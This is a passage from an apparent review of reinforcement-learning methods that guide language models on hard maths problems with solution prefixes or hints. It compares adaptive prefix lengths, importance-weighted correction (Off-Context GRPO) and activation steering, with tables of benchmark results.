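Suppose the prefix length has fallen from 55% to 50% and the success rate from 65% to 60%. Linear extrapolation gives a next length of 40%, but the rule limits the size of each change, so the length falls only to 45%. Problems that looked harder in a test before training get prefixes up to 15 percentage points longer than this base length, and easier ones get prefixes up to 15 points shorter. Over the last fifth of training, an upper limit on prefix length falls to zero, so all prefixes are gone by the end.

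Beliaev compared the method with others at equal training compute, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and difficult maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are pass@1 on 1,000 new problems of the same kind, without any prefix:

| Training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Fixed prefixes, as in PrefixRL | 36.2% |
| One prefix length, shrinking on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
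| Controlled length, without the final withdrawal | 44.8% |
| Controlled length, withdrawn at the end | 48.2% |

Most of the gain over fixed prefixes therefore came from controlling their length, and withdrawing the help at the end added a few points. Target success rates from 37.5% to 62.5% gave similar results. The trained model solved about 17% of the problems on the first try that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts.

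These are large effects, but they come from a single researcher who has not released the training code. The runs were also short, which favours any method that gets successes early. GRPO made only one pass through the data, about 112 steps. In a further comparison, GRPO ran for as many steps as the new method and still did far worse, so the short runs probably don't explain the whole difference. The compute budget also left out the preliminary measurements of difficulty.

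The results seem to contradict Qu and colleagues, who found that one fixed prefix per problem was enough. But they had already pointed out that the models used with AdaBack wrote short responses, and argued that a model that backtracks a lot covers the earlier starting points without a curriculum. Beliaev's models ran without their long-reasoning mode, and his gain over GRPO fell from 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 9 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Adaptive lengths may therefore matter most for models that rarely backtrack, although no experiment has directly varied how much a model backtracks.

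### Correcting for the hint

POPE and PrefixRL update the model as it behaves with the prefix in view, whereas users will only ever give it the plain problem. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for this with an importance weight. The model still writes its responses with a hint in the prompt, but the update changes their probability given the plain problem, and multiplies each token's contribution by

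π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, hint, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. A token that is just as likely without the hint keeps its full weight, while one that the model would never have written without it counts for almost nothing.

Agrawal and colleagues work out what this does to whole responses. If p is the success rate without the hint and q the success rate with it, the average weight is

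- p/q for correct responses,
- (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones.

If a hint raises the success rate from one in a million to one in eight, a correct response counts on average for eight millionths of its usual weight and a wrong one for 1.14 times. They regard this as a strength, because the model gets credit only for what it could have done without the hint, and note that wrong responses still update the model when correct ones have almost no influence.

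But as with exactly weighted demonstrations, the exact correction gives the ordinary policy gradient on average, whatever the hint. On an unsolved problem, this gradient is close to zero. The penalties on wrong responses do not help, because they come from subtracting the baseline q, which does not change the average gradient.

The practical algorithm avoids this because it weights each token separately. A hint probably changes the probability of only a few decisive tokens. Once the model has written those, the response contains the idea, and the remaining tokens are nearly as likely without the hint. The update then mostly teaches the model to complete a solution that already contains the idea, and does little to help it come up with the idea itself.

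The experiments fit this reading. Agrawal and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems that the largest model had failed 64 times. For each problem, they used the shortest of five prefixes that led to a success. They also wrote their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL. "Benchmarks" is the average pass@1 on three sets of new problems, and "hard" is pass@1 on the training problems without help.

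| Method | 7 billion, benchmarks | 7 billion, hard | 3 billion, benchmarks | 3 billion, hard | 1.5 billion, benchmarks | 1.5 billion, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 1.0% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 4.0% | 23.4% | 4.5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 6.8% | 24.0% | 6.1% | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7% | 6.2% | 25.2% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 2.5% |

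Off-Context GRPO had the best benchmark average for every model, but POPE always did better on the hard problems. The difference was large for the 3-billion-parameter model, where the correction removed nearly all the progress that guidance had made possible. Developers who want a better model overall might accept this, but POPE, the uncorrected method, looks preferable for making unsolved problems solvable.

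Agrawal and colleagues conclude that guided training without the correction harms small models. PrefixRL fell below GRPO for the two smaller models, but POPE stayed slightly above GRPO, and they ran each of those experiments only once. These models also write fairly short solutions, so, if Qu and colleagues' reasoning is right, they should show less transfer than a model trained for long reasoning.

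### Do models come to rely on the help?

A model that always trains with hints may learn little beyond how to use them. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) raise this objection in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* and try to measure the effect. They trained models with QuestA, then tested them on the training problems with and without the hint. Removing the hint lowered pass@8 by 27 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 11 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. They take this as a sign that the models depend on the hint.

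A drop by itself proves little, because half a solution would help almost any model, including one that had never trained with hints. It should be compared with the drop for the base model or for a model trained with GRPO, but the paper's main results include neither. When half of the training rollouts came from problems without hints, the drops shrank to 21 and 8 points. This is better evidence that some of the drop comes from training with hints, though the mixture may also have raised the unaided score simply by giving the model practice on problems without them.

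Unaided scores on new problems are more informative. The table gives average pass@8 on four sets of competition problems:

| Training | Qwen, 1.7 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.7% | 50.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| QuestA | 34.8% | 49.9% | 18.2% | 29.7% |
| SAGE | 36.3% | 51.7% | 19.8% | 31.6% |
| HILL | 37.5% | 53.6% | 20.8% | 33.0% |
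| Half hinted, half plain | 35.7% | 51.3% | 18.9% | 30.5% |
| Half hinted, half plain, with steering | 39.5% | 55.8% | 22.6% | 35.2% |

QuestA, which supplied a hint with every question, was slightly worse than GRPO for the Qwen models and slightly better for the Llama models. On the 2024 AIME problems it was worse for all four. So the hints reduced the models' unaided ability, or at least failed to improve it, but did no severe damage. Hints written by the model or its copy worked better, although SAGE's gains of one to three points might disappear if GRPO had the same training time.

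POPE's altered instruction is perhaps the clearest case of a model coming to rely on guidance. Both versions of the training used the same problems, partial solutions and share of unguided problems, but the version that made guided problems easier to solve produced a model that did worse without guidance. Success on guided problems can therefore be a misleading measure of progress, and developers should track success on unguided problems separately.

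The usual precautions are to mix in problems with no help, keep any help short, and withdraw it towards the end, as Beliaev does. *Teach to Learn* (2026) also reduces its hints gradually. In Beliaev's experiment, the model that kept its prefixes until the end still scored almost 15 points more than GRPO without them, so withdrawing the help seems useful but not necessary for transfer.

Le and colleagues propose a different remedy, *activation steering*. During training, they learn a single list of numbers, the steering vector, and add it to the model's internal activations at one layer. They adjust the vector so that, on the plain question, the responses the model wrote with a hint become more probable relative to those it wrote without one. The vector stays in place after training, when no hints are available. It recovered about half of the drop on the training problems and accounted for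 most of the improvement over GRPO on new problems (last two rows of the table).

The vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the missing idea for any particular problem. The hints in this experiment were the first halves of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the vector may mainly reproduce R1's careful way of working. If so, the experiment is better evidence of the general effect of seeing good reasoning than of learning to solve problems the model could not solve before. Le and colleagues found that the vector also improved scores on logic questions and programming without further training, as one would expect if it reproduces a general way of working.
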